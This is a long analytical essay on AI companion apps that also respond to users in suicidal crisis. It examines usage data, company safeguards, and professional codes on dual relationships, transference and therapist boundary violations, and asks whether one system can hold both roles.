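# When One AI System Is Both Intimate Companion and Crisis Responder

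## How one AI system comes to hold both roles

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. The user mostly types, and the replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The companion has an intimate role, and the user expects the relationship to be loyal, private and lasting. Some users also tell their companion that they are thinking of suicide. The same system then has to act as a crisis responder, which means recognising that the user may be in danger, assessing the danger, trying to reduce it and connecting the user with help.

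### Companion apps and general assistants

Replika, released in 2017, is designed as a companion. Each user names and shapes a character, and the company promises on its website that the character is "always on your side". Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, cite a survey in which 88% of 145 Replika users described the chatbot as their "partner". They caution that most studies in this field use small or self-selected samples, and people who volunteer for a survey about their chatbot are probably the ones most attached to it.

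Character.AI, founded in 2022 by two former Google engineers, lets users write characters and chat with their own or other people's. These characters include celebrities, historical figures, a generic friend and a generic therapist. The company reports more than 20 million monthly users, according to *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a critical study from two American consumer groups.

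People use ChatGPT, a general assistant, for tasks such as drafting a letter or checking a fact, but some also form a personal relationship with it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers 1,000 American adults who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT, 64% had used Google's Gemini, and 8% had used Character.AI. These figures count use for any purpose, so they do not show that everyone in the 83% confided in ChatGPT. But because so few used Character.AI, most of the personal conversation very likely took place with general assistants.

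In both kinds of product, the persona, meaning the name, manner and history that the system presents, helps make a relationship possible. Character.AI's characters speak in the first person, refer to a past of their own and may claim to be human when a user asks. With a general assistant, users often create the persona themselves. In the Elon survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 19% had given it a name.

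Memory provides continuity through software that saves facts and passages from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input before its next reply. The underlying model does not change as a person talks to it. Memory still worked poorly in 2025. Smith and colleagues describe Replika users who had to keep reminding the app of their names and interests, but the researchers expected such limits to disappear soon.

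An AI companion is also available at any hour, has no other commitments and can stay on one subject indefinitely. Some companies use this availability to encourage longer or more frequent conversations. Hengesbach and Winters found that Character.AI leaves timestamps out of its chats and sends emails that prompt users to resume a conversation. Microsoft has judged its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, which rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth.

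Whether this amounts to a close relationship depends on the definition. Psychologists who study relationships look for mutual influence that is strong, varied, frequent and long-lasting. Smith and colleagues argue that AI companions do well on frequency and fairly well on variety and duration. In one small survey, Replika users averaged two to three hours a day, and in another, of 92 companion users, the average relationship had lasted almost six months. Companions fall short on mutuality, because a chatbot can change a person's mood and habits, but the person can change little more than the chatbot's wording, and the chatbot has no needs for anyone to look after. People can still confide in a chatbot without mutuality. In the Elon survey, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people.

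### What a crisis responder does

Crisis response starts with noticing suicidal thoughts, which can be hard because people often only hint at them or reveal them gradually. The responder then asks directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and, if the answer is yes, judges how severe the danger is. Suicidal ideation, or thinking about suicide, ranges from a passing wish not to be alive to persistent, detailed thoughts. Planning means that the person has decided on a method, a time or a place. Responders also ask whether the person intends to act on the thoughts and has access to the means to do so. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used set of questions from researchers at Columbia University, starts with a wish to be dead and progresses through active thoughts of suicide to method, intent and a specific plan. It has separate questions about past attempts and preparations.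 The response becomes more urgent the further along that sequence a person answers yes, and the more recent any attempt or preparation is.

What the responder does next depends on that judgement. The responder helps many people write a safety plan, a short personal document that lists the warning signs of a crisis, ways of coping, people to turn to and steps that put lethal means out of reach. The responder also connects the person with help, which can mean emergency services, a doctor, a relative or a crisis line such as 988 in the United States, which anyone can call or text at any hour. Finally, the responder calls or messages in the days afterwards to find out how the person is and whether they received the help.

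In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) review how well human help works for suicidal young people. They work at Crisis Text Line, where human counsellors answer people in crisis by text message, the closest human equivalent to a chatbot conversation. Such services reduce distress in the short term, and young people who use them call them helpful, but there is insufficient evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Some longer treatments, including dialectical behaviour therapy, do better, but most psychosocial interventions for suicidal young people are supported by weak evidence. An AI system that followed every step above would therefore meet a standard based partly on professional agreement and only partly on measured results.

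### How many people use AI in these ways

Estimates of companion use range from 4% to 80%, mainly because researchers ask different questions of different age groups. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a British report, gives the highest figure. It found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion at some point, and about half of those were regular users. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Those who had done so reported more loneliness than the others, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else had caused both.

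The numbers are lower among adults. The Elon researchers classed 27% of American adult internet users as companion users, but their definition includes anyone who uses a chatbot for amusement, which was by far the most common purpose they listed. Only 20% of these companion users, or a little over 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI for company when lonely. That is close to the 4% of American adults who use chatbots for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The best estimate for the share of adults who go to AI for company and would say so is probably in the low single digits.

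More people use chatbots for support than for companionship. In the same Pew survey, from February 2026, 10% of adults used them for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that the share is about twice as high in that age group. Among Americans aged 13 to 17, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% did so in the autumn of 2025. Many people therefore bring their troubles to a chatbot without thinking of it as a companion, and some of the crises that reach these systems will come from them.

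The most useful numbers on crises come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Each week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the same share show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with more than 800 million weekly users, each group includes about 1.2 million people a week.

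Both estimates are rough because, as OpenAI explains, rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 15 in every 10,000 users express suicidal planning or intent, and that a detection system catches all 15 but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag about 25 people, ten of them by mistake. A stricter system makes fewer such mistakes but misses more people who are in danger. The 0.15% figure also leaves out anyone who only hints at suicidal plans or intent. It is a weekly figure, and different people are in crisis in different weeks, so the number over a year must be larger, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. The estimates show only how often people type suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, not whether ChatGPT causes or relieves them.

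In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not update the share of users in each group. If the earlier shares still held, each group would have grown to about 1.35 million people, but OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods and users changed.

In a footnote to its October figures, OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind of risk, "such as both self harm and emotional reliance". For these people, ChatGPT is both an intimate companion and the place where a crisis becomes visible. This overlap matters more here than the totals, but OpenAI did not publish how many users it includes.

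### Two routes into the double role

Few people start using an AI companion for help in a crisis. When researchers asked 59 Replika users why they had started, about half mentioned curiosity and an interest in new technology, 24% wanted support with loneliness, and 8% hoped to improve their mental health. If a user later has a crisis, they are usually already confiding in a companion they started using for other reasons.

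Some respondents in the Elon survey described this. One, who has bipolar II disorder and an anxiety disorder, tells a chatbot everything, including suicidal thoughts, but does not tell family, to avoid worrying them, or a therapist, for fear of compulsory inpatient treatment. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a 29-year-old woman who kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, and who later died. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 Americans aged 14 to 22, found that some turn to AI for emotional support before, or instead of, turning to people. Stories and small interview studies cannot show how common this is, but they do show that it happens for ordinary reasons: shame, cost, waiting lists and not wanting to be a burden.

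Another respondent in the Elon survey called AI a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action", and added that they felt no relationship with it. This person values being able to talk without anyone acting on what they say, but a crisis responder's job is to make sure that someone does act.

The other way an AI system comes to hold both roles is through the decisions of companies and lawmakers. Once people were bringing crises to ChatGPT, OpenAI began to give it the duties of a responder. The company trained its models to recognise distress and point users to crisis lines, and it set up a system that moves sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive safety notifications, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced that adult users could name a "trusted contact" in advance to receive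 such notifications. OpenAI has also worked on recognising risk that becomes clear only over time, from scattered signals in otherwise ordinary conversation. However, Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that safety notifications had not reached the parents they were meant for. Legislators have begun to make the voluntary measures mandatory, and New York and California both require companion operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Zuromski and colleagues remark that regulation is moving ahead of the evidence on what a safe conversation between a young person and an AI looks like.

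There is a real case for giving both jobs to one system. The companion is available at three in the morning, the person already trusts it, and if its memory is good, it may notice a change over months of conversation. A hotline counsellor answering a stranger's call has no such trust or history to draw on. But companies often design companions to hold a user's attention and deepen attachment, and Zuromski and colleagues suspect that this conflicts with the limits a responder has to set. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles on AI as a therapist. The most common safety worry was how such a system would handle suicidality. Close behind was constant availability, which may bring people to a companion in a crisis but might also leave them dependent on the software and less inclined to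 seek professional help.

Can one system be both a good companion and a good crisis responder to the same person? If not, which role should take priority?

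## Why professional codes restrict dual relationships

Psychologists, counsellors and social workers have long considered whether a helper should have a second role with the person they help, such as friend, employer or lover. They call this a dual relationship. *Dual Relationships in Counselling* (Nigro and Uhlemann, 2004) reports that dual relationships were the second most common ethical dilemma that respondents described in Pope and Vetter's 1992 survey of more than 1,300 psychologists. Professional codes prohibit the combinations of roles that are likely to do harm and allow the rest. The codes apply only to people, but the reasoning behind them can also help in deciding which roles an AI system should combine.

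### Three sources of risk

The psychologist Karen Kitchener set out that reasoning in 1988. She started from role theory, in which every social role carries expected behaviours, rights and obligations. Role conflict arises when one role calls for behaviour incompatible with another. Most people hold several roles without trouble, so Kitchener identified three features that separate the dangerous combinations from the ordinary ones.

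Harm becomes more likely as the expectations of the two roles become less compatible. Nigro and Uhlemann give the example of Jane, whose counsellor is also her employer. Jane expects her counsellor to listen impartially, but the same person evaluates her at work. Mentioning that she has not been able to concentrate for weeks would be useful in counselling but may count against her at work, so she has good reason to keep quiet about it.

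Risk also grows as the obligations of the two roles diverge, because the helper may lose objectivity or feel divided loyalty. Suppose Jane's counsellor is also her employer, and she needs a month off in the busiest season. A counsellor should encourage her to take it, but an employer needs her at work, so the helper has a motive to judge her healthier than she is, perhaps without being aware of it.

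Kitchener's remaining concern was the gap in power and prestige, which makes exploitation easier. A student who depends on a professor for grades and references may not feel free to refuse the professor's offer of a business venture. In therapy, the gap is partly one of knowledge. Kitchener and Harding wrote in 1990 that clients may be in no position to protect their interests or evaluate the professional's advice. A client's agreement to a second relationship is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

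Kitchener assumed that the ethical prohibition on dual relationships should become stricter as the risk of harm rises. Her guidelines are an argument about how roles work, not evidence of measured harm to patients. They are still useful for examining an AI companion because they don't mention a licence or a consulting room.

The companion's two roles bring expectations and obligations that are hard to reconcile. A crisis responder may have to contradict the user, involve other people and hand the conversation over, while the user expects loyalty and privacy from a companion. The company's interest in keeping the user talking further divides the companion's obligations.

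The balance of power is harder to judge. A user can rename a companion, rewrite its character or delete it, which no patient can do to a therapist. But the user has disclosed a great deal and may depend on the replies, and the company can change or withdraw the product without the user's consent. The company therefore holds most of the power over the user, even if the user feels in charge of the character.

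### The psychologists' code

The American Psychological Association's (APA) *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010) turns similar concerns into enforceable standards. Under standard 3.05, a "multiple relationship" exists when a psychologist in a professional role with someone also has another role with that person, has a relationship with someone close to them, or promises either of them a future relationship.

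Psychologists must avoid a multiple relationship if it could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or if it risks exploiting or harming the client. Under the code, multiple relationships without these risks "are not unethical". What counts as reasonable depends on what other psychologists would judge reasonable in similar circumstances. If a harmful multiple relationship develops unexpectedly, the psychologist must take reasonable steps to resolve it in the client's best interests.

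Standard 3.05 applies to psychologists who already have a professional role. Standard 3.06, on conflicts of interest, is closer to the companion's situation because it covers psychologists about to take one on. They must decline the role if a personal, financial or other interest or relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their work or expose the client to harm. A psychologist would have to consider this standard if a close friend asked for therapy, or if they had a financial stake in keeping a client attached. Any therapist paid by the session has some interest in continuing, but Standard 10.10 limits how far they can act on it by requiring them to end therapy once the client clearly no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed.

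The rules on sex leave much less to judgement. Standard 10.05 forbids sexual intimacy with current therapy clients, and 10.06 forbids it with people the psychologist knows to be a client's close relatives, guardians or partners. Psychologists may not end the therapy to get around that rule. Under 10.08, they must wait at least two years after therapy before any sexual relationship with a former client, and even then may begin one only "in the most unusual circumstances". The psychologist must show that there has been no exploitation, taking into account factors such as the length and intensity of the therapy and the client's mental state.

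Standard 10.07 covers the opposite order, in which the sexual relationship comes first, and it is stricter. Psychologists do not accept former sexual partners as therapy clients, with no waiting period or exception. This is the standard closest to the case of a romantic companion whose user later needs help. The parallel is imperfect, since an AI system has no sexual past with anyone and a crisis conversation is not a course of therapy. Still, the rule reflects the profession's low confidence that a former lover can become an objective clinician, however much time has passed.

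The code is more permissive in emergencies. Standard 2.02 allows psychologists to provide services for which they lack the necessary training when no other mental health services are available, but they must stop as soon as the emergency ends or appropriate services become available. The standard does not mention role conflict, so it would not by itself allow a psychologist to treat a former partner. It suggests that an AI companion should help in the emergency, get the person to appropriate care, and not continue as their therapist afterwards.

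### Other professions and the revised codes

Counsellors and social workers have similar rules. The Canadian Counselling Association's 1999 code requires counsellors to wait at least three years before sexual intimacy with a former client, a year longer than the APA. The ban is indefinite if the client is clearly vulnerable to exploitation because of an emotional or cognitive disorder, which would cover many people who have sought help in a suicidal crisis. In *Avoiding Exploitive Dual Relationships*, Gottlieb (1993) points out that the National Association of Social Workers in the United States already had a rule against dual relationships in its 1979 code. He found such a rule in all the major mental health codes of the time, including those of psychiatrists and family therapists.

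Members of these professions still disagree about particular cases. In 1988 Debra Borys surveyed 4,800 American psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers, about half of whom replied. She asked half of each group what they thought was ethical and the other half what they actually did, so that answers about principle would not influence answers about practice. Most of those asked about ethics rated five things as never ethical: sex with a current client, sex with a former one, selling a client a product, giving therapy to an employee, and inviting a client to a personal party. Psychiatrists were stricter than the other two professions about social and financial involvements, and both psychiatrists and social workers were stricter than psychologists about incidental ones, such as accepting a gift.

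Two of the main American codes are under revision. The American Psychological Association (APA) released a draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), which received more than 2,650 comments, according to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025). The revision was still unfinished in August 2026, when the task force was due to discuss the "current draft" at the APA's convention, according to the programme page *Ethics Committee Presents*.

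The American Counseling Association (ACA) is replacing its 2014 code. It aimed to send the final text to its governing board in autumn 2026, according to the National Board for Certified Counselors' *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026). The ACA also promised publication that autumn in its own notice, *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), but in late November its press page (American Counseling Association, 2026) had no announcement of a new code, so both older codes appear to be still in force.

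The APA draft keeps the test of likely harm and the exception for emergencies. The existing standard on conflicts of interest restricts taking on a professional role when a personal relationship would interfere, and the draft also restricts taking on a personal role when an existing role would interfere. It would add a requirement that, when conflicting roles emerge unexpectedly over time, psychologists explain the conflict and the potential for bias to the people involved and, where necessary, clarify, change or withdraw from their roles. A chatbot's role changes in a similar way when a user who came to it out of curiosity begins to confide in it and later mentions suicide, but no one is responsible for explaining that the relationship has changed.

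### Which role comes first

Most of the professional literature is about therapists who might become a client's friend, lover or business partner. An AI companion usually starts as the friend or lover and becomes a helper later. Nigro and Uhlemann's survey gives some idea of whether professionals think the order matters. They asked counsellors in British Columbia to rate 39 activities on a five-point scale from "never ethical" to "always ethical", and analysed 206 replies. The table shows the two strictest ratings for six of the activities.

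| Activity | Never ethical | Ethical under rare conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming friends with a client | 70.4% | 21.4% |
| Starting to counsel a friend | 46.1% | 35.4% |
| Hiring a client | 76.7% | 17.5% |
| Starting to counsel an employee | 68.0% | 15.0% |
| Counselling relatives | 64.1% | 22.8% |
| Becoming friends with a former client after two years | 17.0% | 31.1% |

Counsellors were much more likely to rule out befriending a client than counselling a friend. Nigro and Uhlemann did not test this difference for statistical significance, but the same people answered both questions, and a gap of about 50 respondents out of 206 is too large to attribute to chance. The gap for employment is in the same direction but smaller.

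The survey included no question about reasons. One plausible explanation is that a client has already revealed private matters to someone with professional authority, so a later friendship starts out unequal. A friend who asks for counselling starts from a more equal position and knows the counsellor as a person. People also ordinarily admire helping a friend in trouble.

This lends modest support to the companion, which moves from friendship towards help. Of the counsellors surveyed, 81.5% thought that counselling a friend was never ethical or ethical only under rare conditions, and 91.8% thought the same of befriending a client. They disagreed mainly about whether to allow rare exceptions, and few regarded either arrangement as normal practice. They were also stricter about relatives than about friends, which suggests that tolerance falls as the existing tie becomes closer. A companion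 that a user calls a partner may be more like a relative than a casual friend.

The response rate was 39%, and Nigro and Uhlemann suspected that counsellors with more permissive views were less likely to reply. Men were more tolerant than women of both befriending clients and counselling friends. The survey is more than twenty years old and concerns counselling, which normally runs over many sessions. Nobody asked these counsellors about staying on the phone with a suicidal friend until someone else arrived, and probably few of them would call that unethical.

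### Gottlieb's model and an eight-month companion

Under the APA's test, psychologists must judge what could reasonably be expected to cause harm. Gottlieb tried to make that judgement more systematic, building on Kitchener's guidelines. In his model, professionals compare relationships on three dimensions: how much power the professional has, how long the relationship lasts, and how clearly it has ended. They must rate each dimension from the client's point of view and, when unsure what the client feels, choose the more cautious rating.

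A woman might talk to an AI companion every night for eight months, name it, think of it as her partner and tell it things that nobody else knows. If she then tells it one night that she is thinking of suicide, the role of crisis responder would be added to an existing intimate relationship.

Gottlieb's model begins with the existing relationship. Power is low if the two people regard each other as peers, and high if there is a clear difference in power together with "profound personal influence". The woman might well describe her companion as an equal, but it may strongly affect her mood, and she has no comparable influence over it or the company. Gottlieb's instruction to be cautious suggests rating power as high.

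Duration is somewhere between intermediate and long. Gottlieb rated six months of therapy as intermediate in one of his examples. He included duration because he assumed that power grows with time, but counting months understates the contact in this case. Two hours a night for eight months comes to about 480 hours, compared with about 26 hours for six months of therapy at one hour a week.

The relationship is at the high-risk extreme of the last dimension because the woman and her companion have no agreement about when, or whether, it will end.

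Gottlieb advises against considering any further relationship if at least two of the three ratings are at the high-risk end. The companion's high power and indefinite ending meet that threshold, so Gottlieb's model rules out the second role at the first step. But this result depends on the power rating. Someone who saw the companion as little more than an interactive diary would rate its power as low, and the model would give no clear answer.

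Gottlieb's remaining steps are still informative. In the next one, the professional rates the proposed relationship. A crisis responder has considerable power, but the contact is normally brief and has a definite end. Those limits would make the new role less worrying if the companion relationship did not continue after the crisis.

The professional then uses Kitchener's criteria to assess how far the two roles conflict, and declines the second role if they are highly incompatible. Next, the professional consults a colleague, ideally one who knows both the professional and the client. A companion has no colleague to consult in the middle of a conversation unless the company provides a human reviewer or some substitute. Finally, the professional explains the risks and alternatives to the client and gives her time to think. If she cannot or will not consider them, the professional should regard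 her as at risk and decline the second role. Someone in a suicidal crisis is poorly placed to weigh the risks and alternatives, so a company that took this step seriously would have to explain the companion's crisis role long before it was needed. OpenAI does a small part of this by letting users name a trusted contact in advance.

The model fits the companion badly in several respects. Gottlieb assumed that the psychologist is always in a professional role towards the client, but the companion entered this woman's life as an intimate. He also designed the model for someone considering a second relationship and excluded cases where several already exist. A general assistant trained to respond to suicidal users can fill both roles from the first conversation, before the user has decided what the relationship is.

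The most serious mismatch is in what happens after a refusal. A psychologist who declines to treat a friend can refer the friend to someone else and remain a friend, but if the companion declined to respond in any way, the woman would be alone with her suicidal thoughts after confiding in the one listener she trusted. Gottlieb can't reasonably be read as recommending that. His advice makes more sense if the company applies it earlier, when it decides how intimate to make a product whose users will predictably include people in crisis. The company can still decline a role at that stage without abandoning anyone.

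Older advice by Roll and Millen, which Gottlieb summarises, comes closer to the companion's situation because it concerns psychologists whose acquaintances ask them for therapy. Roll and Millen recommended avoiding such treatment if possible. A psychologist who went ahead should consult others, maintain boundaries, recognise when to end the treatment and be prepared to lose the friendship. A company whose product is the friendship would find that last condition hard to meet. A responder that needs to keep the relationship will find it harder to tell the user something unwelcome.

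One of Gottlieb's cases shows how a friendship can also take away someone's access to help. A psychologist met a former patient at a party two years after her therapy had ended, and she proposed a friendship. He explained that she would have to give up the right to consult him professionally, and she agreed. The friendship faded. More than a year later she asked him for treatment, and when he declined and offered a referral, she was furious and hung up. Gottlieb criticized the psychologist for taking her agreement at face value, without asking what she needed from the relationship, consulting a colleague or allowing a waiting period.

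Gottlieb acknowledged that nobody had yet tested his model empirically. He also assumed that the professional using it would be competent and able to reason independently of personal needs, which he admitted was not always realistic.

### Where no other help exists

Strict separation of roles is easiest in a city with plenty of therapists. In a small town, the only counsellor may also shop at the client's store or have a child in the same class as the client's. Nigro and Uhlemann point out that turning such a client away to avoid a dual relationship may leave the client with no counselling at all. The professional who might advise on the problem can be a two-hour drive away.

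Survey support for this argument is mixed. Borys found that rural practitioners were more accepting than urban ones of social and financial involvement with clients and of combining two professional roles, and that they had more financial relationships with clients. In British Columbia, rural counsellors ran into clients by chance more often than urban ones did, but the two groups differed in their ethical ratings of only one of the 39 activities, using a gym where they sometimes met clients. The rural counsellors seem to have tolerated more contact without loosening their standards in general.

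The APA also allows for scarcity outside emergencies. Under standard 2.01, a psychologist with closely related training may treat someone who has no access to appropriate services, while making a reasonable effort to gain the missing competence. Here too, the concern is that a strict rule could leave a person without care.

The same concern is the best argument from the professional literature for letting a companion respond to a crisis. A user who hides suicidal thoughts from family and therapists may have only the companion to talk to, much as residents of a remote town may have only one counsellor.

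The rural exception is a weaker excuse for an AI companion, because a company can put a crisis line on the screen or bring in another system within seconds, while a rural counsellor cannot produce a second counsellor. The counsellor also did not cause the shortage of help, whereas a companion may contribute to one if the user gradually stops confiding in other people. It is uncertain how often this happens, but if it does, the company can hardly defend the double role on the grounds that the user had nobody else. The exception therefore supports an immediate response and active efforts to connect the user with other people, but gives much less support to a companion becoming the user's long-term source of treatment.

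### Rules for people, applied to software

None of these codes binds an AI system. The APA code covers psychologists, and only in their scientific, educational and professional work. The APA can expel a member who breaks it, and a state licensing board that has adopted the code can take away a licence. A chatbot has no membership or licence to lose. Offering a character called a therapist does not make the chatbot's maker subject to the code, and the APA states that it did not intend the code as a basis for civil liability.

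Professional codes do not bind ordinary friends. Someone who sits up with a suicidal friend and then calls for help is both intimate and crisis responder, and has broken no professional rule. Even a psychologist's purely private conduct falls outside the profession's code. A defender of AI companions can reasonably object that if the companion is a friend, we should judge it as one rather than by professional codes.

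That objection is persuasive against anyone who thinks the double role is wrong in itself, but less so against Kitchener's reasoning, which depends on features of the relationship. A human friend usually has no employer that profits from the friendship and isn't also a friend to millions of other people. Friends also need help in return. A commercial companion therefore differs from an ordinary friend in its obligations and power more than its conversation suggests.

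The codes apply to some of the people who build these products. Under the existing APA code, a psychologist who helps design or evaluate a companion as part of professional work is responsible for that work. If the company's demands conflict with the code, the psychologist must make the conflict known and try to resolve it. The 2024 draft lists artificial intelligence as an area of professional activity. It includes a request that psychologists make reasonable efforts to ensure that any technology they help create is consistent with the code's core principles, but this request is among the principles, which the APA does not enforce. The ACA plans to address AI in separate guidelines that it can update more quickly than its code. Such documents can guide a company's counsellors and psychologists, but its engineers and executives have no professional obligation to follow them.

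## What clinical experience shows about transference and boundary violations

Kitchener explained why some combinations of roles would be expected to cause harm, but she did not measure that harm. Psychotherapists have more direct experience. For more than a century, patients have fallen in love with them, and some therapists have responded by becoming the patient's lover, rescuer or substitute parent. The evidence about what followed consists of a few surveys and many individual cases, most of them reported by other therapists.

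### Freud on a patient's love

In transference, a patient directs feelings and expectations from earlier relationships at the therapist. Someone with a critical father, for example, might hear criticism in a therapist's neutral question. Countertransference is the therapist's own emotional reaction to the patient. *Emotional Responses to Suicidal Patients* (2018) explains that Freud used the term only for reactions that came from the therapist's unresolved conflicts, but clinicians now often include everything the therapist feels towards the patient.

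In *Observations on Transference-Love*, Freud (1915) discussed a woman who declares her love for the male doctor analysing her. He had noticed that such declarations tended to come just as the patient was approaching a painful memory. She lost interest in the treatment, said she was well and would talk only about her love. Freud concluded that she had been fond of the doctor for some time and was now unconsciously using that affection to avoid the memory. If she moved to a second doctor, she would fall in love with him too, and then with a third. The analyst therefore had no reason to attribute her love to his own charm, and remembering this would help him control his countertransference.

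Freud opposed telling the patient to suppress her feelings. He compared this to summoning a spirit from the underworld and sending it back without asking it a single question. The patient would feel humiliated, and the analyst would learn nothing.

Some people favoured a compromise in which the analyst told the patient that he returned her feelings, avoided anything physical and gradually made the relationship calmer. Freud objected that the treatment depended on truthfulness, and that an analyst who demanded complete honesty from his patients would lose his authority if one of them caught him pretending. He also doubted that analysts had enough self-control to stop at a little tenderness.

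If the analyst returned the patient's love, she would get what she asked for but lose the treatment. She would repeat in a real affair the patterns she needed to remember and understand, and nobody would be in a position to help her change them. Freud rejected the hope that an analyst could use a lover's influence to persuade her to do the difficult work of analysis. He compared such an analyst to the pastor in a joke who tries to convert a dying insurance agent, but fails and leaves with an insurance policy.

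Freud advised the analyst to help the patient trace where her love came from, without discouraging it or responding to it. He admitted that this course had "no model in real life". He thought a patient who was sure that the analyst would not give in could safely describe her fantasies, and that after treatment she would be freer to love someone else. He conceded that the method failed with a few patients and the analyst had to withdraw.

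Freud did not dismiss the patient's love as unreal. It repeated childhood patterns, but he thought all love did. He argued that the analyst must not act on it because the analyst had evoked it by starting the treatment. Even if the patient was willing, the responsibility was entirely the analyst's.

Freud gave no figures, and his theory remains disputed. Psychoanalysts have never agreed on a single definition of transference, and many other therapists do without the concept or reject it, according to *Psychiatrist-Patient Boundary Issues Following Treatment Termination* (2001). It is easier to accept Freud's practical argument that a therapist who has become a patient's lover is in a poor position to ask her questions she does not want to hear, whatever caused her feelings.

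### Crossings, violations and the slippery slope

Freud was less strict in practice. He sent patients postcards, lent them books, gave one a meal and analysed his own daughter. The American psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard mention these episodes in *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993) to show why later therapists had trouble defining the limits of their role. Their paper used "boundary crossing" as a neutral term for any departure from usual practice, and "boundary violation" for a crossing that harms the patient. In *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* (1998), they reserved "crossing" for the benign cases, as most people now do. The table gives examples from both papers.

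| Area | Harmless or potentially helpful | Harmful or potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Writing a letter on the patient's behalf | Writing to rebuke the patient's employer |
| Time | Taking calls between sessions (therapists disagree about this) | Holding hospital sessions from 2 to 6 in the morning |
| Place and space | Attending the funeral of a patient's child | Following a patient into the toilets to continue the conversation |
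| Money | Openly agreeing to treat someone free of charge | Letting an unpaid bill grow without discussing it |
| Gifts and services | Sending flowers after a long-awaited birth | Having the patient clean the office and fetch lunch |
| Clothing | Asking a patient to roll up a sleeve for a blood pressure reading | Dressing seductively |
| Language | Using first names, in some cases | Making cruel remarks and calling them therapeutic |
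| Self-disclosure | Acknowledging that a painful experience is familiar | Describing one's own fantasies or finances |
| Physical contact | Accepting an embrace from a patient whose son has just died | Hugging the patient after every session and saying "I love you" |

The same act can be a boundary crossing or a boundary violation, depending on the patient and the circumstances. Gutheil and Gabbard paid particular attention to whether the therapist and patient could discuss it afterwards. One therapist, tired after a frustrating session, blurted out that she was going away to see her sick mother, and the patient left looking worried. When she raised this at their next meeting, he told her that his mother had always burdened him with her problems, and the slip became useful material for the therapy. Violations are more often repeated than crossings, and the therapist and patient usually don't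 discuss them productively.

An AI companion has few of these boundaries. A romantic one says "I love you" as part of the service, and nearly everything about it would fail a checklist written for therapists. Gutheil and Gabbard's test of harm is more useful here because it depends on how a particular habit affects a particular user.

The "slippery slope" describes how small departures from professional boundaries can build up to sexual contact. A sudden move from talking to intercourse is rare. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a common sequence in which therapist and patient start using first names, and personal conversation begins to displace the clinical work. Pats on the shoulder become hugs. The two meet outside the office, then over lunch, perhaps with alcohol, then for dinner and films, and finally have sex.

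Gutheil and Gabbard also warned that not all boundary crossings, or even violations, lead to sexual misconduct or are evidence of it, although juries and licensing boards often assumed that they were. In one Massachusetts case, the licensing board inferred a sexual relationship from the "undisputed level of intimacy" between a doctor and a patient, but the doctor was eventually exonerated.

### What happened to patients who had sex with a therapist

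The most-cited figures on harm come from Kenneth Pope and Valerie Vetter's *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists* (1991). Pope and Vetter sent a one-page form to 1,320 American psychologists and received 647 usable replies. Half of the respondents had seen at least one patient who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist, and together they reported 958 such patients, 87% of them women.

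The respondents judged that 866 of these patients, or 90%, had suffered harm as a result. Only 17% of those harmed had fully recovered. Of all 958 patients, 11% had needed hospital treatment at least partly because of the sexual relationship, 14% had attempted suicide and 1% had died by suicide. Even when sex began only after therapy had ended, the respondents saw harm in at least 80% of cases.

Pope and Vetter urged great caution in interpreting these results. The data came from the memories and opinions of patients' later therapists, who decided for themselves what counted as harm. Some may have been too quick to blame a colleague, and others may have been too lenient, since earlier research had found that therapists who had had sex with a patient were biased against finding harm in other people's cases.

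The sample also excludes anyone who never went back to therapy. Some of those people may have felt no harm and needed no further help, so leaving them out would make the 90% figure too high. Others may have been too distrustful to see another therapist, or may have died before they could, which would make it too low. The survey cannot show which error is larger.

The 14% and 1% figures show how many patients attempted suicide or died by suicide at some point, but not how much the therapist contributed, which is the hardest thing to establish. Almost a third of the patients had experienced incest or other sexual abuse in childhood, and 10% had been raped before the relationship with the therapist. People in therapy often have a raised risk of suicide anyway, and the survey had no comparison group. Respondents reported whether hospital treatment was partly a result of the sexual relationship,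 but the form had no such question about suicide attempts or deaths.

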